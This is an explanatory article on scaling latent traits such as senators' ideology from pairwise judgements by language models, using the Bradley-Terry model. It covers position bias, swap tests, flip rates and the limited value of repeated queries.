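# Scaling Latent Traits with Pairwise Judgements from a Language Model: Position Effects, Repeated Matchups and Answer Extraction

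## How pairwise answers from a language model become a scale

Pairwise scaling turns many judgements about which of two items has more of a trait into a number for each item. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, asking people to compare lifted weights, handwriting samples and opinions. In the past few years, researchers have begun asking large language models the same kind of question. The researcher shows the model two items, asks which is more conservative or better argued, records the answer and repeats this with other pairs. A statistical model then uses the answers to place all the items on one scale.

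Political scientists have placed senators, federal agencies and tweets on such lines. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for 1,271 debate arguments, and *PairScale* (2025) does so for attitudes in two political communities on Reddit. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using the method on conference submissions to find the papers that most need another reviewer.

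The line represents a latent trait, a property that nobody observes directly and that the researcher estimates as a number for each item. Ideology is the standard example. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, explains that one can infer a politician's position from behaviour, such as votes, or from other people's perceptions, such as the choices of campaign donors. Wu places language models much closer to the second method, although their training text also contains a good deal about what politicians did. The language model acts as the judge, and a matchup is one unordered pair of items that the model is asked to compare.

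### Why comparisons and not scores

A language model can rate items directly, for example by scoring each speech from 1 to 9, or compare them in pairs. Rating takes one question per item, while comparisons can take one per pair. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, chose comparisons to scale tweets by how much aversion each expressed to Republicans or to Democrats. They distrusted direct ratings because nobody can tell how the model arrived at a 6 or what a 6 means, and because the ratings may shift with the prompt or with an update to the model. They argued that comparisons are easier to make and pick up finer distinctions.

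Carlson and Montgomery (2017) had earlier used pairwise comparison with human coders. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, online workers compared political texts two at a time, and the resulting scores were more reliable than direct ratings by experts.

The advantage may not carry over to language models as clearly as the method's popularity suggests. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested direct scoring and pairwise comparison on three sets of political texts that people had already compared. The direct scores bunched together. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave most of 935 campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Comparisons did better than these plain scores. But the study also tested a refinement of direct scoring, which averages the possible digits,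 weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A model that puts 60% on 6, 30% on 7 and 10% on 5 then yields 6.2, which can remove much of the bunching.

With that refinement, direct scoring did as well as comparisons and often better. The largest model tested, Qwen 2.5 72B, was given five worked examples before each question. Its comparisons reproduced the human ordering with rank correlations of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 on the three datasets (1 would mean an identical order), and its weighted scores reached 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66. However, comparisons had the smaller error in estimating the size of the gaps between texts on two of the three datasets.

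The weighted average needs the probability of every digit, and commercial services often don't return these. When Licht and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, the service left out at least one of the digits for typically more than 90% of texts. A researcher who gets only text back therefore has a decent reason to use comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier result on question difficulty that also favors comparisons. In that result, comparisons by ChatGPT-3.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.404, against 0.183 for its direct ratings. A researcher with full access to an open model should at least try weighted scores first, since they need far fewer calls.

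### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to get from answers to a scale is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a score λᵢ (lambda) and ties the scores to the answers through one equation:

log [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = λᵢ − λⱼ

The left side is the log-odds that i wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss. An item wins when the judge picks it as having more of the trait. Two items with equal scores each win with probability 0.50. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a win probability of 0.73. A difference of 2 gives it odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. Each further increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

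Under this equation, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, because odds multiply along the chain. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect the arguments that lead to the model. They begin with the statistician I. J. Good's 1955 argument that requiring odds to multiply in this way leads to Bradley-Terry.

Among 102 items there are 5,151 win probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model has to reproduce them all from only 101 free parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock-paper-scissors as an example it cannot fit, since no three scores can make rock beat scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beat rock. A judge can also produce a cycle like this, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. The software may still return a tidy scale, so the researcher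 has to check how well the model fits to notice the problem.

There are 101 free numbers, not 102, because the answers don't determine where zero lies. Adding 10 to every score would change no win probability, since only the differences between scores matter. Researchers therefore fix the origin by convention, either setting one item to zero or making the scores average zero. Turner and Firth's guide to their software package, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), illustrates this with statistics journals, where a journal "wins" whenever a paper in another journal cites it. With *Biometrika* fixed at 0, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* scores −0.48 and *Communications in Statistics* −2.95. With the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* fixed at 0 instead, *Biometrika* scores 0.48 and *Communications in Statistics* −2.47, so every gap stays the same. The gap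 of 0.48 implies that *Biometrika* should win 62% of its exchanges with the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and in the data it won 498 of 818, or 61%.

The software fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. At those scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For a given schedule of matchups, the fitted scores depend only on the win totals. This makes the method easy to understand, but it also means that anything that gives an item extra wins raises its score, even if it has nothing to do with the trait.

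If every item is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items in the order of their win totals, but it also estimates the distances between them. The model is also useful because many studies ask only some of the pairs, and an item that won three of its four matchups against strong opponents should then rank higher than one that did so against weak ones. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes a test by Liusie and colleagues in which simple win ratios and Bradley-Terry performed almost identically on complete sets of pairs, while Bradley-Terry had a small, consistent edge on partial sets.

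The idea behind the equation goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927), which started from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone used that inconsistency as the unit of measurement. A handwriting sample that beats another 55% of the time lies close to it on the scale, while one that wins 99% of the time lies far from it. The method did not allow "equal" as an answer, and the scale's zero point was arbitrary, as in the later model.

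Thurstone converted percentages to distances with the normal curve. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a version that uses odds while writing about chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two versions usually give very similar fits in practice. Both infer distances from inconsistency in the judge's answers, which matters when the judge is a computer program that may give the same answer every time.

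### Which pairs to ask

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 matchups, because each item can be paired with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten items make 45 matchups and a thousand make 499,500. Researchers with long lists therefore ask the model about only a sample of matchups, which they have to choose with some care.

The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items the judge has compared. Putting all the items on a single scale requires a connected graph, in which one can follow the lines from any dot to any other. If a researcher compares Democrats only with Democrats and Republicans only with Republicans, the fit produces two unrelated scales. Adding 5 to every Democrat's score would not change the predicted answer for any compared pair, so the data do not determine whether the most conservative Democrat is to the left or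 the right of the most liberal Republican.

A single matchup across party lines would connect the graph, but maximum likelihood would make the gap between the parties infinite, because the only evidence about it would be one answer in one direction. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the general point that a connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite scores require each group to have at least one win against the other, however the items are divided into two groups.

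Connecting all the items takes only a small share of the possible comparisons. One of the datasets that Licht and colleagues used contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings and 38,348 compared pairs, well under 1% of the roughly six million possible. Each statement was compared with about 22 others on average, and it would take the removal of 17 statements to disconnect the graph.

### The senator study

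*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (Wu, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that set the pattern for language models. The team had ChatGPT-3.5 compare every pair of 102 US senators, which took 5,151 matchups and avoided the problem of sampling pairs. (There were more than 100 senators because some were replaced during a term.) They scaled three traits: position from liberal to conservative, support for gun control, and support for abortion rights. Existing methods often fail on narrow policy questions like the last two because senators produce too little relevant data, and the team hoped that a language model would have already learned from the available data in training.

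The basic prompt named two senators and asked which was more liberal. Wu later used the same form to compare 123 federal agencies in 7,503 matchups, with three open models as judges: "Which agency is perceived to be more liberal: [Agency 1] or [Agency 2]?" Part of the appeal of such a prompt is that it has very little to adjust. It doesn't define "liberal" or provide evidence, so the meaning of the trait comes from the model's training.

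When Wu, Nagler and colleagues asked which of two Republicans was more liberal, the model often answered that neither was. One of two conservatives can be more liberal than the other, but the model tended to respond as if the question presupposed that at least one of them was a liberal. For pairs of Republicans, the team therefore asked which was more conservative.

Without that change, the "neither" answers would have counted as ties, and matchups among Republicans would have contributed little to their order. Most of the remaining information would have come from their matchups with Democrats, where the answer to who is more liberal is much the same whichever Republican is in the pair. The Republican half of the scale would have shrunk towards a single point, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for evidence of party unity.

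Combining the two questions on one scale assumes that "more conservative" is the exact reverse of "more liberal" in the judge's answers. Scores from the two wordings had a correlation of 0.997, which supports this assumption. Any two scales that separate the parties will correlate highly, however they rank people within each party. But if the party averages lie four within-party standard deviations apart on both scales, an overall correlation of 0.997 still requires a correlation of about 0.985 within the parties. For this judge and this trait, the choice between the two words seems to have mattered very little when the model named somebody.

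The team fitted each senator's score relative to that of Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. The ideology scale correlated strongly with existing measures of senators' ideology.

### Where the procedure can enter the scale

Two researchers could use the same language model, senators and equation and still get different scales. The fit depends on recorded wins, and researchers make several decisions when turning a pair of names into a recorded win.

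The prompt has to name one senator first. If the judge favours the first name and the researcher's script always lists names alphabetically, senators early in the alphabet will win some comparisons for reasons unrelated to ideology. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes how this bias appears in judges that return probabilities. The probability of choosing A when A comes first and the probability of choosing B when B comes first do not add up to one.

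Next, the researcher decides how many times to ask the model about each pair. Wu, Nagler and colleagues ran their matchups through the model three times. The standard fit assumes that contests are independent, so it counts three identical answers about a pair as three pieces of evidence, even if the second and third were almost certain to match the first.

Each reply then has to be converted into a label. Chat models tend to explain their answers, and in the tweet study GPT-3.5 typically wrote a paragraph about its choice. Both studies used a second prompt to extract the winner's name from the prose. An extraction error turns a win into a loss or a tie, and it would not be visible in the final table of scores.

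Some replies name no winner. Both teams counted these as ties, worth half a win to each side, which pulls the two scores together. Another researcher might discard the ties and estimate the distance between the two scores from the remaining matchups, or might suspect that "neither" was a refusal and carried no information about the trait.

The last step is to fit a statistical model to the answers, with or without a term for the order of presentation. The fitting method must also handle items that win or lose every matchup, because plain maximum likelihood gives them infinite scores. Wu, Tucker and colleagues used bias-reduced estimation, a penalised form of maximum likelihood that keeps every score finite. The score of an unbeaten item then depends partly on the penalty.

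## Showing each pair in both orders and measuring the position effect

Many language models favour one of the two positions in a comparison prompt, which can severely distort the scale if the names in each pair are in alphabetical order. Suppose 102 senators are equally conservative and the judge picks the first name 88% of the time. The first senator in the alphabet would win about 89 of 101 matchups and the last about 12, so the fitted scale would rank the senators alphabetically.

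Shuffling the order of each pair prevents this tilt, but a single answer still doesn't show whether the model chose an item for its content or its position. A swap test can separate the two by presenting the same matchup in both orders and comparing the answers, which takes twice as many queries. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, reported how often each judge kept its choice after a swap. Most of the judges in that study favoured the first position, while many newer ones favour the second.

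### Running the test

The researcher sends the prompt with A first, then sends it again in a fresh conversation with B first, keeping the wording and settings the same. The researcher then records which item each answer refers to, since "Text 1" means A in the first prompt and B in the second. A script that skips this step will count consistent answers as changed, and vice versa.

If the judge has to pick a winner, each matchup has four possible outcomes. A can win twice, B can win twice, the first place can win twice, or the second place can win twice. The last two are flips, because the winning item changed when the order did. (A judge that may also answer "tie" produces more combinations, which need a coding rule of their own.)

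Two statistics summarise the test. Swap consistency is the share of matchups in which the same item wins in both orders. The first-choice rate is the share of all answers, over both orders, that pick whichever item came first. A consistent matchup always adds one first-place choice and one second-place choice, so only the flips can move the first-choice rate away from 50%. If F is the share of matchups in which the first place wins twice and S the share in which the second place does, then:

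swap consistency = 1 − (F + S)

first-choice rate = ½ + ½ (F − S)

Swap consistency measures how often the judge flips, but not in which direction. The first-choice rate shows the net direction, but consistent matchups pull it toward 50%, and it is exactly 50% even for a judge that flips on every pair if half the flips go each way. Together, the two numbers determine F and S.

### From flips to a position effect

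The position effect, δ (delta), is the amount that being shown first adds to an item's log-odds of winning. The log-odds that A beats B are (λ_A − λ_B) + δ when A is shown first and (λ_A − λ_B) − δ when A is shown second. A researcher who shows the pair in only one order can't separate δ from the gap λ_A − λ_B.

If two items are equal and the judge has no position effect, each answer is a coin toss. If the answers are also independent, each of the four possible outcomes across the two orders has a probability of 25%, and half of all matchups flip. With a position effect of 2 logits, the item shown first wins with probability 0.88 in either order. The first position then wins both times in 78% of matchups and the second position wins both times in about 1%, so 79% of matchups flip.

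Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use the same reasoning to derive a ceiling on the flip rate from noise alone. If a judge picks its preferred item with probability p each time, and its choices vary only by chance, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate therefore points to a position effect. The study had four families of open models compare answers to 194 prompts. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Gemma's rate would be expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the item shown first 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen fit either noise or a milder position effect.

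The gap between the items matters as well, as these calculations from the model show:

| Gap between items | Position effect | First place wins twice | Second place wins twice | Swap consistency | First-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 78% | 1.4% | 21% | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 49% | 0.9% | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96% | 50% |
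| 4 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 88% | 56% |

Swap consistency can be 50% both for an unbiased judge comparing equal items and for a strongly biased judge comparing unequal ones. With the position effect fixed at 2, the first-choice rate drops from 88% to 56% as the gap between the items widens, so a judge can look almost balanced just because the items are easy to tell apart.

The ratio of first-place flips (F) to second-place flips (S) is the same whatever the gap. It equals e raised to the power 2δ, or about 55 to 1 when the position effect δ is 2, so half the natural logarithm of F/S estimates the position effect. This assumes independent answers and the same effect in every matchup. If the judge favours the first place for some pairs and the second for others, the flips partly cancel and the estimate is too small. The estimate is also unstable when one kind of flip is rare, and infinite when that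 kind never occurs.

### Twenty writing samples and five prompts

The R package pairwiseLLM, which helps researchers scale writing samples, includes the results of a 2025 experiment. Its *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes the material as 20 short passages on why writing is hard to assess, ranging from a few blunt sentences to a dense paragraph about validity. Eleven models compared all 190 pairs for overall quality in both orders, using five prompts. Four of the models did so both with and without reasoning first, for a total of 75 sets of results.

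Swap consistency ranged from 77% to 95%, and the first-choice rate from 38% to 58%. The first-choice rate was below 50% in 63 of the 75 sets, so these judges mostly favoured the sample shown second. All five prompts included an instruction not to be swayed by order. One told the judge to shuffle the samples mentally, and another told it not to default to the first sample. Some judgements still flipped when the order was swapped, but the experiment had no prompt without such an instruction for comparison.

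A first-choice rate close to 50% can still mean that nearly all the flips favoured one position. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3 had a first-choice rate of 56% under the second prompt and 45% under the third. If every pair received a valid answer in both orders, all 24 flips favoured the first position under the second prompt, and 20 of 22 favoured the second position under the third. Only the instructions had changed. DeepSeek-R1's position effect varied just as much with the prompt. Under the prompt that warned against defaulting to the first sample, 30 of its 31 flips favoured the first position.

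The archived table also has a p-value for each set of results, which the package now warns against using. The old test treated all 380 answers as independent coin tosses, although the two answers about a pair are linked and each passage appears in 19 pairs. The package also warns that a large p-value is no evidence that a position effect is absent.

One result for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, shows the problem. Under the fourth prompt with reasoning off, it flipped on 12 pairs and chose the second place every time. The archived p-value is 0.238, which most readers would take as showing no position effect. But if position had no influence, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and all 12 would go in one direction by chance only about once in 2,000 experiments. The old test missed this because it also included the 178 consistent pairs, which contain no information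 about direction and diluted the evidence from the 12 flips. pairwiseLLM has since switched to a test that uses only the flips. That test still treats pairs with a passage in common as independent, so its p-values are also somewhat too optimistic.

With 190 pairs, a swap consistency of 90% has a standard error of at least 2 percentage points. Average consistency under the five prompts ranged only from 87% to 89%, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one prompt to another. The more useful finding is that a prompt can easily change the direction of the flips.

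### The same judge on essays and on summaries

Across the five prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had first-choice rates between 44% and 52% on the writing samples, which looks close to balance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found something very different when they used the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. They asked three judges about pairs of summaries in both orders, allowed "tie" as an answer, and counted the verdicts that changed:

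| Judge | Changed verdicts | First place twice | Second place twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The percentages that the study prints beside these counts are shares of the changed verdicts, not of all comparisons. The second position won in both orders in 87% of changed verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which makes the first two judges look alike and the third look quite biased. If the counts cover the same 1,000 SummEval comparisons that the study analyses elsewhere, the shares of all comparisons are 79%, 27% and 7%. The "other changes" are probably cases in which the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

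Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model with a position term. Converted to the definition of δ used here, their estimates are −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value means that the summary shown second has the advantage. The shortcut from the flips gives similar values for GPT-4o-mini (−1.2) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.3). It gives −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but neither estimate for that model can be precise because only one flip went in the other direction. If −4.7 were accurate, the second of two equally good summaries would be about 110 times as likely to win as the first.

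The two tasks differ less than they appear to. On the writing samples, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning flipped 93 times over the five prompts, and 75 of those flips favoured the second place. It favoured the first place under only one prompt. So the model mostly preferred the second place in both experiments, but this was hard to see in the first-choice rate for the writing samples because only about 10% of pairs flipped.

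The number of flips differs enormously, probably in large part because some items are closer in quality than others. The 20 passages were written to range from worst to best, and the top passage beats the bottom one in either order. Two summaries of the same news article are often about equally good, so position can more easily decide the result. The prompts also differed, since those for the writing samples warned about order and required a winner. Because these differences occurred together, their separate contributions can't be determined.

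GPT-4o-mini's position bias also seems to vary by task. It favoured the second position on SummEval by about ten to one, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first-shown answer won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A swap test on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, so a researcher who wants to scale senators should run the test on pairs of senators.

### Errors gather on close pairs

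Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tried to measure judges' error rates without knowing the right answers. Six models compared 100 texts of each of five types: paragraphs of invented words, paragraphs of random English words, advertising slogans, short poems and scientific abstracts. Every model judged all 4,950 pairs within each type in both orders, replying only with 1 or 2.

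The simpler version of the method assumes a uniform error rate ε, meaning the judge is equally likely to be wrong on every pair and in either order. Li estimates this rate from each text's wins minus its losses. Without errors, the best of 100 texts would score 99, the next 97, and so on down to −99. Errors pull these scores towards zero. Li simulates judges with different error rates and picks the rate whose scores match the observed ones.

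For short poems and ChatGPT (here GPT-4.1 mini), the best match was an error rate of 13%. Under a uniform error rate ε, a flip occurs when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), or about 23% here. The model flipped on 39% of pairs, which would require a uniform error rate of 27%, about twice the estimate.

The likely reason is that errors cluster on certain pairs. If the judge flips mostly between poems of similar quality, the ranking stays almost the same, and a method that estimates errors from the ranking will detect few. For slogans, poems and abstracts, all six models flipped between 1.7 and 2.3 times as often as their estimated error rates imply. Such clustering is mostly good for scaling, because an error between neighbours distorts a ranking less than one between the top and the bottom, but it also means that a single error rate describes a judge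 poorly.

Some flip rates were higher than any uniform error rate could produce. A judge choosing at random would flip on about half the pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped on 88% of slogan pairs and 77% of abstract pairs. Qwen 2.5 72B chose the same position in both orders for all 4,950 pairs of random-word paragraphs, so it flipped on every one. Li treats an error rate near 50% on meaningless text as desirable because there is no right answer, but Qwen was not choosing at random.

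Li also estimates two error rates, one for when the better text comes first and one for when it comes second. For ChatGPT on poems, these were 15.5% and 10%, so it slightly favoured the text shown second. The two rates were similar for most models and text types, and Li describes the position effects as close to the uniform error.

That conclusion is hard to accept for the most extreme cases. A judge that always picks the second text has an error rate of 100% when the better text comes first and 0% when it comes second. Li's search capped both error rates at 50%, which also keeps the predicted flip rate at or below 50%. For Gemini on slogans, the search gave error rates of 41% and 29.5%, which imply a flip rate of about 46%, but the actual rate was 88%. So two similar error rates in this study don't show that the position effect was small.

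The study also varied the prompt by leaving out the type of text, translating the question into Chinese, or dropping the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the question). Each variant changed the flip rate, up or down, by an average of 24% to 30% of its original value across the models. Some flip rates changed much more. On abstracts, Qwen's rose from 20% to 71% with the Chinese prompt, and Gemini's fell from 77% to 36% when the prompt no longer mentioned that the texts were abstracts.

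To study the role of closeness directly, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had 15 judges compare each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent on two benchmarks, MT-Bench (general questions to chatbots) and DevBench (software development). Swap consistency was lowest for systems that won about half of their comparisons and rose as the win rate moved towards 0 or 1. It was only very weakly related to the length of the answers and prompts.

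Part of that curve comes from how the study scores flips. A flipped comparison counts as half a win, so a system whose comparisons all flipped would have a win rate of exactly 50% and appear evenly matched, however good it was. The real link between closeness and flips is probably weaker than the plot suggests, but other evidence supports it. In Li's data, flips were generally more common on meaningless paragraphs than on poems or slogans. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) swapped the order of answers from a clearly stronger and a clearly weaker model, and the stronger one won overall in every run. The study notes that this result is weak evidence about near-ties, which it did not swap at scale.

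Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the position bias also depends on the task. GPT-4 was almost balanced on MT-Bench but favoured the first position on DevBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was balanced on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second position on DevBench. Consistency also varied between benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same winner in both orders in 57% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 23% on DevBench.

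### Measurements on newer judges

Better models have smaller position effects on average, with large exceptions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Their measure is the distance of the first-choice rate from 50%, ignoring direction. These are some of the results on MT-Bench, in percentage points:

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
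|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

A judge's brand doesn't predict its position bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are near opposite ends of the list. Repeatable answers don't indicate low bias either, because a judge that always picks the second position would get a perfect score for repeatability. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased of the 21 judges and also the most repeatable of the 16 that the team tested for repeatability, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when it saw the same prompt again.

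The small distances again call for caution because they can come from balanced flips or easy pairs, and ties can distort the measure too. The distance for Llama 3.3 70B was 5.7 points, which would require flips on at least 11.4% of pairs if every answer had named a winner. But Norman and colleagues report a flip rate of 7.7% for this judge on the same benchmark. The two figures must come from different samples or include ties, so F and S can't be reliably worked out by combining them.

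Judges usually flip more often on harder questions. The median flip rate among the 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. So a pair can be close for the judge even when one answer is plainly right, if the judge can't identify it. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed most often with the correct answers on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench.

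Using a small model as the judge is still risky. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's rate is well above what noise alone can produce.

The evidence closest to political scaling comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated published political science studies with a model called JEV. Two of the studies had similar flip rates, 8.8% and 8.5%, but the model favoured the second-listed statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first and was within 0.3 points of balance in the second. Flip rates alone would not have shown this difference. Chance explains little of either flip rate, because the model changed its winner in only 1.4% of cases when it saw the same request again.

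The position effect did little harm to the final scale in this case. Scores from one set of orders correlated at 0.982 with scores from the reversed set, as one would expect if about 9% of pairs flip and most of those pairs are close. This result doesn't show that the harm would be small for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, or for a script that always lists the same items first.

### Causes, and whether reasoning helps

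Researchers know more about when position effects appear than about why. The effects vary with the judge, the task, the prompt and how close the items are, and changing any of the first three can reverse their direction. A fixed tendency in the model, such as favoring whichever item comes first, is therefore unlikely to explain them on its own. Most prompts also label each position, for example as "Text 1" or "A", and a standard swap test can't separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

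*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) recorded the internal activations of four judges (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) while they compared a pair in one order. A simple linear classifier used these activations to predict whether the verdict would flip in the other order, and it did better than predictions made without them. This may eventually let researchers save money by swapping only the pairs likely to flip. It doesn't establish what causes the flips, because the classifier could be detecting the judge's uncertainty about a close pair.

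Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on a judge's sensitivity to order. In the pairwiseLLM experiment, it raised average swap consistency from 90.2% to 92.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 89.2% to 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 90.3% to 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1 it lowered consistency from 87.9% to 83.9%, and 152 of that model's 153 flips with reasoning favoured the second place. These differences are modest, and reasoning wasn't the only change for the Claude models, which also ran at a higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. GPT-5.1 used only a low level of reasoning.

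*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that answered immediately, and measured how much their judgements differed between the two orders. Answering immediately always reduced the average squared difference, which gives extra weight to large disagreements, but sometimes increased the average unsquared difference. So written reasoning sometimes made the typical disagreement smaller but produced more extreme ones. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the reasoning model o1-mini had a swap consistency of 76% on MT-Bench and 84% on DevBench, compared with 82% and 83% for the older GPT-4.

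The larger 2026 comparison doesn't show whether reasoning changes the position effect, because Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off in models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 to compare all judges on equal terms. Those models may do better or worse with it on. A researcher who plans to use reasoning should therefore run the swap test with reasoning on, at the same reasoning level and temperature as in the main study.

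## Asking the same question again: what repeated matchups add

A researcher with calls left over after one full set of matchups can ask about the same pairs again in at least three ways. They can send the identical prompt a second time (a repeat), put the two items in the opposite order (a swap), or phrase the question differently (a rewording). Each costs one call per pair, but they reduce different errors:

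| Second call | Errors it can average out | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Chance | Position, wording, quirks of the pair |
| Swap | Chance, position | Wording, quirks of the pair |
| Rewording | Chance, wording | Position, quirks of the pair |

Repeating a matchup averages out only the errors that can vary between calls. A judge that picks an item because it comes second will probably pick it again when given the same prompt, so more repeats would not reduce that error.

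A rewording also has to leave the task unchanged. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave language models a multiple-choice test under several prompts. Four of the prompts produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt because every prompt had to keep the same answer format. Scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have attributed 70% of the variance in the final estimate to prompts.

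The largest source of error differs between judges. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, asked judges about the same pairs of answers under many wordings, in both orders and several times each. They measured how much of the disagreement between calls came from chance, wording, order, and order effects that varied with the wording. Chance accounted for 76% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, two open models. Order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, so repeating the same question would help much less with them.

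### Why repeats are not independent evidence

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that two items' scores fully determine how often one beats the other, but real pairs depart from this. Suppose the scores of two senators imply that the judge should pick A as more conservative 70% of the time, but a much-quoted article in its training text describes B as more conservative. The judge might pick A only 20% of the time. A hundred repeats would measure that 20% precisely, and the standard fit would count each one as independent evidence for lowering A's score. A hundred matchups between A and various other senators would also depart from the model, but those departures would tend to cancel out.

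The correlation between repeats, ρ (rho), measures how much repeats of the same matchup share their departure from the fitted model's prediction. Suppose the model gives the favourite a 70% chance of winning in each of many pairs. If each pair behaves like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, ρ is 0 and every repeat is new evidence. If the favourite wins every time in 70% of the pairs and loses every time in the other 30%, ρ is 1 and a second call adds nothing to the first.

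If a single answer has variance σ², the average of m answers about the same pair has variance

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

The formula comes from adding up m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by m². With three calls and ρ = 0.8, the factor is (1 + 1.6)/3, or about 0.87. The two extra calls reduce the variance by only 13%, so the three calls are equivalent to 1/0.87, or about 1.15, independent calls. A fit that treats them as independent uses a factor of 1/3, which understates the variance by a factor of 2.6 and the standard error by a factor of about 1.6.

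| ρ | Worth of 3 calls | Worth of 10 calls | Most that any number can be worth | Standard error too small by, with 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit | 1 (correct) |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

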